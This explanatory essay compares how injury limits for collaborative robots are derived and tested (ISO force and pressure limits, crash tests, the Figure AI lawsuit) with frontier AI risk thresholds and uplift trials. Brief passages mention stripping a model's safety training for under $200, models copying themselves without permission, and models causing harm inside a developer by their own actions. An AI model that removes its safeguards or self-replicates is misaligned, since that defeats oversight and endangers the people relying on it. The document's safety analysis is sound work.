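ISO responded in November 2023 with ISO/PAS 5672, a specification of test methods. It covers the properties and calibration of the instruments, and how to take and analyse measurements. It has separate methods for crushing and for impacts. Engineers can measure an impact with either a moveable measuring unit or a fixed one, whose reading they have to convert.

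The conversion matters because a fixed instrument can't recoil as a free hand would. In the spring model that ISO uses to turn force limits into speeds, the two forces are related by

$$F_{\text{free}} = F_{\text{fixed}}\sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_R+m_H}}$$

where $m_R$ is the effective mass of the robot and $m_H$ that of the body part. With a 15-kilogram robot and a 0.6-kilogram hand, the force on a free hand is only about a fifth of the reading on a fixed instrument.

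The specification doesn't prescribe a particular instrument. It also doesn't cover friction and shearing, who is responsible for the tests, or how to identify contact hazards. Two laboratories that follow it should get similar forces for the same contact, but they may choose different contacts to test.

A more lifelike instrument won't necessarily make test results more consistent. DGUV's *Umrechnungshilfe für biomechanische Grenzwerte* (2022), a guide to converting the limits, explains that each part of the body has its own stiffness because of its skin, muscle, fat and bone. DGUV's institute and the Magdeburg researchers used their volunteer data to work out how different body parts deform under load, and an instrument could copy this. But Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, weighs the accuracy of detailed models against the need for controlled,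 comparable measurements. A crude spring that every laboratory uses in the same way may be more useful for a pass-or-fail test than a more realistic instrument whose results few laboratories can reproduce.

### One collision, two possible limits

Suppose a robot comes down on a worker's hand resting on a table, detects the contact and backs off a fraction of a second later. Early in ISO/TS 15066, contact counts as clamping if the body part can't recoil, so this would be clamping because the table blocks the hand. Later definitions in the document add that clamping lasts for an extended time and an impact is short, so this would be an impact. The force limit is therefore 140 newtons if the assessor follows the early definition and 280 newtons if they follow the later ones.

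Many people seem to choose the higher limit. A white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria, which Kirschner and colleagues quote, counts contact of up to half a second as an impact if the person can withdraw afterwards. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) does the same for a trapped body part as long as the robot doesn't clamp it. DGUV also allows a brief peak up to the impact limit.

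Kirschner and colleagues identified five ways to assess this collision and applied them to four commercial robots:

- **Count it as an impact and use ISO's speed formula with a hand of 0.6 kilograms.** The robots may then move at 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second.
- **Count it as an impact, but give the trapped hand an infinite mass.** The permitted speeds fall to between 0.28 and 0.40 metres per second.
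- **Do the same, but calculate the robot's effective mass for its actual pose.** This gave 0.55 metres per second for the Franka Emika robot, the only one of the four with a full model available.
- **Measure the force and apply the clamping limit of 140 newtons.**
- **Measure the force and apply the impact limit of 280 newtons.**

For the Universal Robots UR10e, the choice between the first two methods changes the permitted speed by a factor of more than four. The team didn't test the highest speeds because it expected forces above 500 newtons, the most its instrument could take. In the spring model, a UR10e moving at 1.25 metres per second would hit a trapped hand with about 1,130 newtons.

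It did test the speeds calculated by treating the hand's mass as infinite. It measured each robot at two places, one 20 centimetres nearer the base than the other (10 centimetres for the KUKA).

| Robot | Effective mass by ISO's rule (kg) | Speed tested (m/s) | Force nearer the base (N) | Force farther out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 10.87 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 5.54 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
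| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.75 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5 | 11.35 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

Five of the eight forces exceeded the impact limit, and all eight exceeded the clamping limit. The Franka robot would pass at one place and fail at the other under the impact limit, and fail at both under the clamping limit. The tested speeds were also about 8% to 10% lower than ISO's formula gives for 280 newtons, so at the full permitted speed the forces would probably have been a little higher. (One of the paper's authors, Sami Haddadin, who had led the German crash tests, disclosed that he held shares in Franka Emika.)

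The paper also reports the opposite error for a worker's back, where it concludes that the formula mostly predicts too much force and so slows robots unnecessarily. This is doubtful, because the speeds the paper lists for the back don't match the limit of 420 newtons. With the paper's own masses and stiffness, the formula allows the Franka robot 1.02 metres per second, but the paper lists 0.63. At 0.63 metres per second, the formula predicts 260 newtons, which is less than the 300 recorded nearer the base but more than the 237 recorded farther out.

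Kirschner and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the formula for brief contact with a trapped body part. Measuring the force is safer but slow. Finding the right speed for one contact point and one body part took them about 0.87 hours, including half an hour of preparation and around six trials. Three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, even without measuring pressure, and the engineer has to repeat the tests whenever the installation changes. The researchers call this uneconomical for flexible workplaces. The time required also gives companies a reason to test fewer contacts than they should.

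They propose measuring each robot model in advance and publishing maps of the force it produces at different speeds and positions, so that an engineer could start testing at a speed likely to pass. They also want ISO to use one pair of words for whether a person can recoil and another pair for how long the contact lasts. This change would take almost no effort and would remove the ambiguity about the hand on the table.

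### The rule for a robot's effective mass

ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as the payload, including the gripper, plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An engineer can calculate this estimate from a data sheet, although Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer's figures for only one of their four robots.

The rule ignores the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Robotics researchers account for both with a formula from Oussama Khatib:

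$$m_u = \left(u^{\mathsf T} J\,M_q^{-1} J^{\mathsf T} u\right)^{-1}$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the collision, $M_q$ describes the inertia of the joints in the current pose, and $J$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the point that touches the person.

ISO's rule can be far off even for a very simple robot, such as a uniform 12-kilogram rod that swings around a joint at one end. The rule gives the rod an effective mass of 6 kilograms. By Khatib's formula, the effective mass is 4 kilograms at the free end, so the rule is too cautious there. The rule is not cautious enough at the middle of the rod, where the formula gives 16 kilograms, or for an impact along the rod's length, where the rod can't give way and its effective mass is infinite.

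Experiments on real arms show the same dependence on position. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports that the impact force of a UR10e and a smaller KUKA arm changed with the distance and height at which they struck. The paper explains this with a simplified three-joint arm whose effective mass varies from point to point. In the Munich tests, each robot hit 27% to 46% harder at the place nearer its base, although its speed and the mass calculated under ISO's rule were the same at both places.

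Researchers who want faster robots emphasize cases where the rule is too cautious. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe its results as conservative, and Benzi and colleagues write that it can greatly overestimate the mass. For the Franka robot, for example, the rule gives 5.54 kilograms, but the calculation for its pose gave only 2.9.

Yet the more accurate mass led to a worse prediction. Using it allowed the Franka robot to move at 0.55 metres per second, and the measured forces were 413 and 347 newtons, well above the limit of 280. With ISO's overestimate of the mass, they had been 289 and 228. The overestimate apparently made up for something missing from the spring model, so correcting the mass alone could make the robot more dangerous. According to Kirschner and colleagues, a realistic model would also have to include how quickly the robot senses contact and how far it travels while braking.

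The Techman robot, by contrast, produced more force than the rule predicted. In the spring model, a force of 427 newtons at 0.28 metres per second requires an effective mass of about 31 kilograms, nearly three times the rule's estimate. The test can't show how much of the difference came from the arm's pose and how much from motors that kept pushing.

Overestimating the robot's mass can also lead an engineer to underestimate the force on a free hand. This happens when the engineer uses the spring model to convert a reading from a fixed instrument. For the Franka robot, using 5.54 kilograms instead of 2.9 would reduce the converted force by about a quarter.

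### What ISO changed in 2025

The revised ISO 10218-2 of February 2025 lists the contact limits in Annex M and gives guidance on validating applications that allow contact in Annex N. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022) reports that the drafts reserved the word "collaborative" for applications and dropped the idea of a collaborative mode or speed. The change in wording fits the test results, since the same arm can pass or fail depending on where it touches a hand.

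ISO almost certainly didn't change the limits. Zanella and colleagues write that ISO moved them into Annex M "unchanged". On an undated page, DGUV lists "verified limits" among the purposes of the latest version, but that describes an aim. DGUV adds on the same page that committees have received the results of the later volunteer experiments and will consider them in the next revision. The Mainz pressures that the Magdeburg team disputed are therefore still in the standard.

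Annex M is only guidance, like the annex of limits in the 2016 specification. ISO could have made it binding, as it did with Annex L, which covers the distance a robot must keep from people under speed and separation monitoring. The standard's binding clauses do cover power and force limiting and the verification of biomechanical limits, so a company that allows contact has to address the subject, but it could in principle justify different numbers. Following Annex M also doesn't give a machine the EU's presumption of conformity, which the Slovak edition from ÚNMS SR (2025) ties to the binding clauses. After an accident, though, a company that had exceeded the limits in Annex M would probably have to explain why.

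The Mainz data also influenced a new rule in ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself. The rule creates a class of weak robots with less demanding requirements for safety functions. A robot qualifies if its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms and it can't exceed 0.25 metres per second or 50 newtons even at its full capability. Ferraro, Freda and Pera, who work at Italy's public accident insurer, write in *New standards for industrial robots* (2025) that the standard refers to the Mainz study and that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain at every point on the body that the study covered.

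The Mainz measurements contradict this. At the chewing muscle, half of the volunteers felt pain by 15 newtons and 95% by 31. Ferraro and colleagues also calculate that 50 newtons on half a square centimetre gives 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below ISO's pressure limit of 110 for the temple and chewing muscle, but most of the volunteers' pain thresholds were below that limit too. They also noticed that the standard gives the minimum contact area as half a square centimetre in one place and one square centimetre in another. Using the larger area would halve the calculated pressure. A blunt push from a robot in this class can hurt someone but is unlikely to injure them seriously.

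ISO plans to revisit the limits. An earlier proposal to revise ISO/TS 15066 had been abandoned by February 26, 2025 (ISO stage 00.98). DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards institute, lists a new project on "biomechanical thresholds and data" that began on June 23, 2025, with the planned number ISO/AWI 15066-1. The project's title covers contact with "robots or moving machine parts", so the new limits may apply to other machines too. The responsible working group also deals with validation methods, which should make it easier to define the limits and the tests together.

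In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) also expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own. For now, ISO lists the 2016 specification as current but due for revision.

### What accident records can show

If the limits were badly wrong, injury figures might show it. Nelson Shea presented German figures from Umbreit for 2011 to 2018, when accidents with industrial robots caused between 72 and 170 injuries a year that kept someone off work for at least three days. Up to five a year led to a new pension, for example after the loss of a hand, and up to two people a year died. The number of robot applications grew greatly over the period, but injuries did not rise with it.

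That is encouraging evidence about robot safety in general, but it can't validate the contact limits. The figures cover all industrial robots, including those behind fences. The limits are also meant to prevent painful knocks and small bruises, which would rarely keep anyone off work for three days, so these statistics might look the same even if ISO's pressure limits were three times too high.

A useful record would include minor contacts and the hours people spent within reach of the robot. For each contact, it would give the body part, the force and whether the contact hurt. Many robots already detect collisions, so companies could start by logging these and asking the worker what happened.

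### The Figure AI lawsuit

A dispute over humanoid robots shows why a comparison with a pain limit needs those details. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the US company Figure AI, sued it for wrongful dismissal in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). According to Newsio, his lawyers say the company fired him in September, days after his most direct safety complaints. He says he had warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull.

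The complaint describes impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot. According to the news site Futurism, Gruendel alleges that the impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain" and estimates the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

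The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As identifies the pain threshold as the one in ISO/TS 15066. Its text is a chatbot's summary of the complaint, so this detail is much less certain than the rest.

Even if the "twenty times" figure is correct, it could mean very different forces. ISO's force limit for the skull is 130 newtons, and twenty times that is 2,600. Researchers have found skull fractures at 2,000 to 3,000 newtons when the contact area was small, so 2,600 could break a skull but isn't twice the force required. Twenty times the impact limit for the hand or chest, 280 newtons, is 5,600, which fits the allegation better. Gruendel may also have compared pressures rather than forces. Anyone judging the claim would need to know the body part, the speed, the contact area, the instrument, and whether the robot was running a program that it would use near people.

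ISO 10218-2 would cover only some of the hazards of a humanoid like Figure 02, which has worked in a BMW plant. The standard excludes hazards that arise from mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform, and it doesn't apply to consumer products. A humanoid that works in a home, or that loses its balance and falls on someone, would need limits and tests from elsewhere.

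## How frontier AI thresholds are set today

Frontier AI developers mostly write their own risk thresholds, whereas a company that installs a robot can look up the force limit for a hand in an annex written by an ISO committee. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define such thresholds too (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The companies' choices also affect the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU.

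### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The lower threshold concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain or make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage and use it. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate programs called classifiers check requests and answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also vets users who need an exemption, pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

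A model crosses the higher threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. The model would let this team do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to break reliably.

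Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a number for the lower threshold. In an uplift trial, volunteers had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the ASL-3 threshold was 2.8 times the score of a control group working without Claude. The control group scored 25%, so the threshold was 70%. The table that lists the 2.8 figure gives no reason for choosing it over 2 or 4.

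In the most important decision, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards even though the model fell below the threshold, at 2.53 times the control group's score. The company was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need" for them. It has since required them for every model of similar or greater general ability, which it judges by automated tests. Anthropic seems to apply the safeguards unless it can show they are unnecessary. This is cautious, but someone still has to judge how much doubt is enough to require them.

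Anthropic admits it is still quite unsure how much risk these models pose. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

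Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these promises apply.

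The collective action argument has some force, because a threshold that binds one company doesn't restrict other companies' models. But it is a better argument for rules that cover every company than for weaker promises. Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy says that having third parties govern all the relevant developers is probably the best way to implement the industry recommendations.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it announced that it had done so. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had held back a new model and limited employees' use of it. Its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. He said the company could extend the delay if progress was still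 unsatisfactory in January.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay behind the announcement, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to slow it down. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety without being required to. But outsiders can't rely on it as they could on a promise, because the company decides when a voluntary delay starts and ends.

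### Thresholds that move

Anthropic also revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. It revised another, for AI speeding up AI research, in April and July that year. It says this second threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

One way to meet the research threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, with automated research plausibly causing much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

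In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, it said the current version had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing to investors, in which Anthropic bases the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast is reasonable when safeguards take months to build, but outsiders have no test result to check.

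In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi (2026) worries that the new wording on biological weapons considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help. He expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, Anthropic will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He objects that a commitment made in advance is supposed to hold even when honouring it seems pointless, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't count. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but has not technically crossed a threshold.

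Thresholds should be open to revision, and ISO sets a poor example by keeping its disputed pressure limits unchanged since 2016. But ISO changes its limits through a committee with members from many countries. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission. The people who may want to release a model can therefore also propose a new threshold for it.

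### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one with Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

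A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, as The Decoder reports, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. This is because a Critical model could be stolen, or cause harm inside the company by its own actions, before any customer uses it.

In cybersecurity, a model can reach the High level by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold vague and points out that AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work. The commentary also calls the Critical threshold extremely high and says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse.

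In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, having rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It based the decision on test results and expert assessments. Here too, a threshold took effect because the company was uncertain, not because a model had clearly passed a test.

Test results help show what a model can do, but they are not evidence that the threshold is in the right place. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Linking an unknown software flaw to damage on that scale requires assumptions about who would exploit it, how quickly the software's owner would fix it, and what would fail in the meantime.

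OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for risks it doesn't yet understand or can't yet test well. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that copy themselves without permission. As with the larynx in the Mainz experiment, a gap in the measurements is not evidence of how serious the harm would be.

The companies also disagree about which harms need a threshold. Anthropic's policy has none specifically for cyberattacks, and Zvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) says Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic design as the other two, with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment.

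### The EU counts operations

The EU's AI Act uses a number that is much easier to check. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). Providers of such models must meet stricter requirements.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it, though nobody would expect the second model to be much more dangerous than the first.

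Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Its main advantage is timing. Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The calculation also needs no dangerous experiments and leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase like "significantly help".

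The main objection to fixed compute thresholds is that, as Toh and Jain note, the relationship between compute and capability changes as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model equal to one that took 10²⁵ operations to train will take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below the EU's threshold. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a fixed threshold.

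Compute is also a poor measure of how a model changes after training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Such a modification hardly changes the operation count but can greatly affect the risk.

The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a round number with no special significance. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, another round number and ten times the European figure. The two thresholds needn't match, because crossing them had different consequences.

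Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Toh and Jain similarly want it to set a minimum level of scrutiny that other tests can raise. That seems the right use for compute, because a large training run is a good reason to test a model, but a small one doesn't show that the model is safe.

European lawmakers set a threshold that is easy to measure, but they left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is harder and matters more. The AI Act requires measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define acceptable risk themselves. Raman and colleagues quote the Code's second draft, from December 2024, which asked developers to state the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model because they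 couldn't keep the risk "below an unacceptable level".

### Starting from an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues would work in the opposite direction, starting with an acceptable risk and deriving a capability threshold from it. The risk model that links the two would also show which safeguards are needed to keep the risk acceptable. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate. British nuclear regulators openly state what risk is acceptable. They consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

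A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work for biological weapons. Suppose $N$ groups try to build a weapon each year, and each has a small probability $p$ of succeeding without AI. If a model multiplies that probability by $u$, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises by roughly $Np(u-1)$. A regulator that tolerates a rise of at most $\Delta$ can therefore accept an uplift of at most

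$$u_{\max} = 1 + \frac{\Delta}{Np}$$

If $p$ is one in 100,000 and $\Delta$ is 0.1 percentage points, the highest acceptable uplift is 6 with 20 groups and 1.5 with 200. A threshold of 2.8, like Anthropic's, would be too strict for 20 groups and too lax for 200, even if success in a planning exercise matched success in the real world.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody knows how many groups would try, or how often they would succeed. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the threshold derived from it may be useless.

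Koessler and colleagues accept this, so they want the estimates only to inform decisions. Capability thresholds don't avoid the problem either. Raman and colleagues observe that they can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. Whoever picks 2.8 has either assumed something about the number of attackers and their chances of success or not thought about them.

The disagreement is about whether a poor estimate is more useful when it is stated openly. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk once a model is finished. They concede that it also creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, so wishful thinking may distort the estimate instead of the threshold. On balance, stating the estimate openly is better, provided the company publishes its assumptions, because an outside expert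 can dispute a figure of 20 groups but can do little with an unexplained 2.8.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, deal with the uncertainty by asking for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. Such a margin is hard to set. Anthropic's early policy required the company to test for dangerous capabilities early enough that a sixfold increase in effective compute would still not take a model past the threshold. Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024 because its methods couldn't confidently predict how capabilities would grow over that increase.

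They also recommend measuring an increase in risk against a suitable baseline. Comparing each model only with the one before can hide a large total increase. If every new model raises an attacker's chances by 30%, each step may look tolerable, but after five models the chances are 3.7 times as high. Anthropic partly guards against this in its threshold for new weapons by suggesting a comparison between a model and a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

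Raman and colleagues would also extend thresholds beyond weapons and cyberattacks to harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, because some of these harms are already happening. But these harms build up over many small decisions, so it is harder to tell which model crossed a threshold. They also want a wide range of people to help set the thresholds.

### Where the data run out

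The four steps used for robot limits show how much of each threshold rests on judgment.

| Threshold | Choosing the harm | Measuring what produces it | Converting it into a threshold | Testing the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Judgment: "catastrophic" damage | Some data, from a planning trial | Mostly judgment: from a better plan to a real attack | Data from automated tests and attempts to break safeguards; judgment about remaining doubt |
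| Anthropic, new weapons | Judgment, with COVID-19 as the yardstick | Almost no direct data, since the weapons don't exist | Judgment about how far scarce expertise holds attackers back | Data from stand-in tasks; expert judgment |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability | Judgment, stated in deaths and dollars | Some data on past attacks, little on attacks of this size | Judgment about attackers and defenders | Test results and expert assessment |
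| EU, 10²⁵ operations | Judgment by lawmakers | No measurement of harm | Some data linking compute to capability; judgment about the cut-off | A calculation from the training run |

Like any capability threshold, Google DeepMind's thresholds face the same difficulty at the third step, because no experiment can follow a dangerous ability all the way to a catastrophe.

The best data behind robot limits comes from the second step, where volunteers reported the same harm that the pressure limits concern. Most of the data behind AI thresholds comes from the fourth step, where developers can run a model through thousands of tasks and learn a good deal about its abilities. But they can't learn how much ability is too much by doing more of this testing.

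## Controlled trials of what people can do with AI

Uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps people, which its test scores don't show. As in the Mainz pain experiment, researchers expose people to a controlled condition and record the effect. The Mainz team raised the force gradually until each volunteer felt pain, but in an uplift trial people usually either have the model or don't, so the result is a difference between groups rather than a point at which harm begins.

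### How the trials work

Researchers divide volunteers at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation. One group gets the AI model, and the other gets ordinary internet access, because an attacker would have that anyway. Both groups do a stand-in task that requires some of the same skills as the dangerous activity without carrying out the activity itself. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI help.

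Researchers often report the result as a ratio, with the AI group's success rate or score divided by the comparison group's. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies that AI helps, which the evidence doesn't always support.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot after hours or swap tips with people in the other group. Pay also matters, because participants with little reason to try hard may do much worse than a determined attacker.

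### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far comes from the research group Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks in the summer of 2025. Together the tasks imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

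The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous material. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, but nobody received scientific instruction. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

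The researchers' preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are too imprecise to show whether AI cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half.

The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and forecasters in a companion study had expected 12% and 27%. The low rates left the trial with little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the change. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

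Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated an average effect of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists in mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects.

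There are two explanations for the weak result. One is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If those skills were the main obstacle, better chatbots might not change much. The other explanation is bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the AI was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial today would probably show more uplift, though nobody can say how much without running it.

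Earlier laboratory studies were too small to be conclusive. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also had too few participants for a statistically significant result. They think direct observation is still useful because it shows where in a conversation safeguards might stop a malicious user without hindering a scientist.

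### The planning trials behind ASL-3

When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 safeguards, it described trials that tested written plans. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), people with the model scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than people with only the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 members and that the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. The institute compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

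Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, but groups this small can't separate the two numbers. An approximate 95% interval for a ratio $R$ of two average scores is

$$R \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}}^2}+\frac{1}{\bar{x}_{\text{net}}^2}\right)}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group, $s$ is the spread of individual scores, and the two $\bar{x}$ are the group averages. The comparison group averaged 25%, so a ratio of 2.53 means about 63% for the AI group. Suppose that each group had nine people and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is an invented but unremarkable figure. The interval then runs from about 1.7 to 3.9. Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass.

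A ratio also has a ceiling. Scores can't exceed 100%, so no model can reach a ratio of 2.8 if the comparison group averages 36% or more. The group's average could rise that high because AI-written material makes the ordinary internet more useful. The threshold would then be impossible to cross, even though dangerous knowledge had become easier to find.

The trial was one of several reasons for the safeguards, and perhaps not the main one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided after its previous release to protect its next top model even if it hadn't yet established a need. The company also relied on other tests and on outside experts, some of whom found Opus 4 different in kind from anything they had tried before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70, and Anthropic released it without the extra safeguards.

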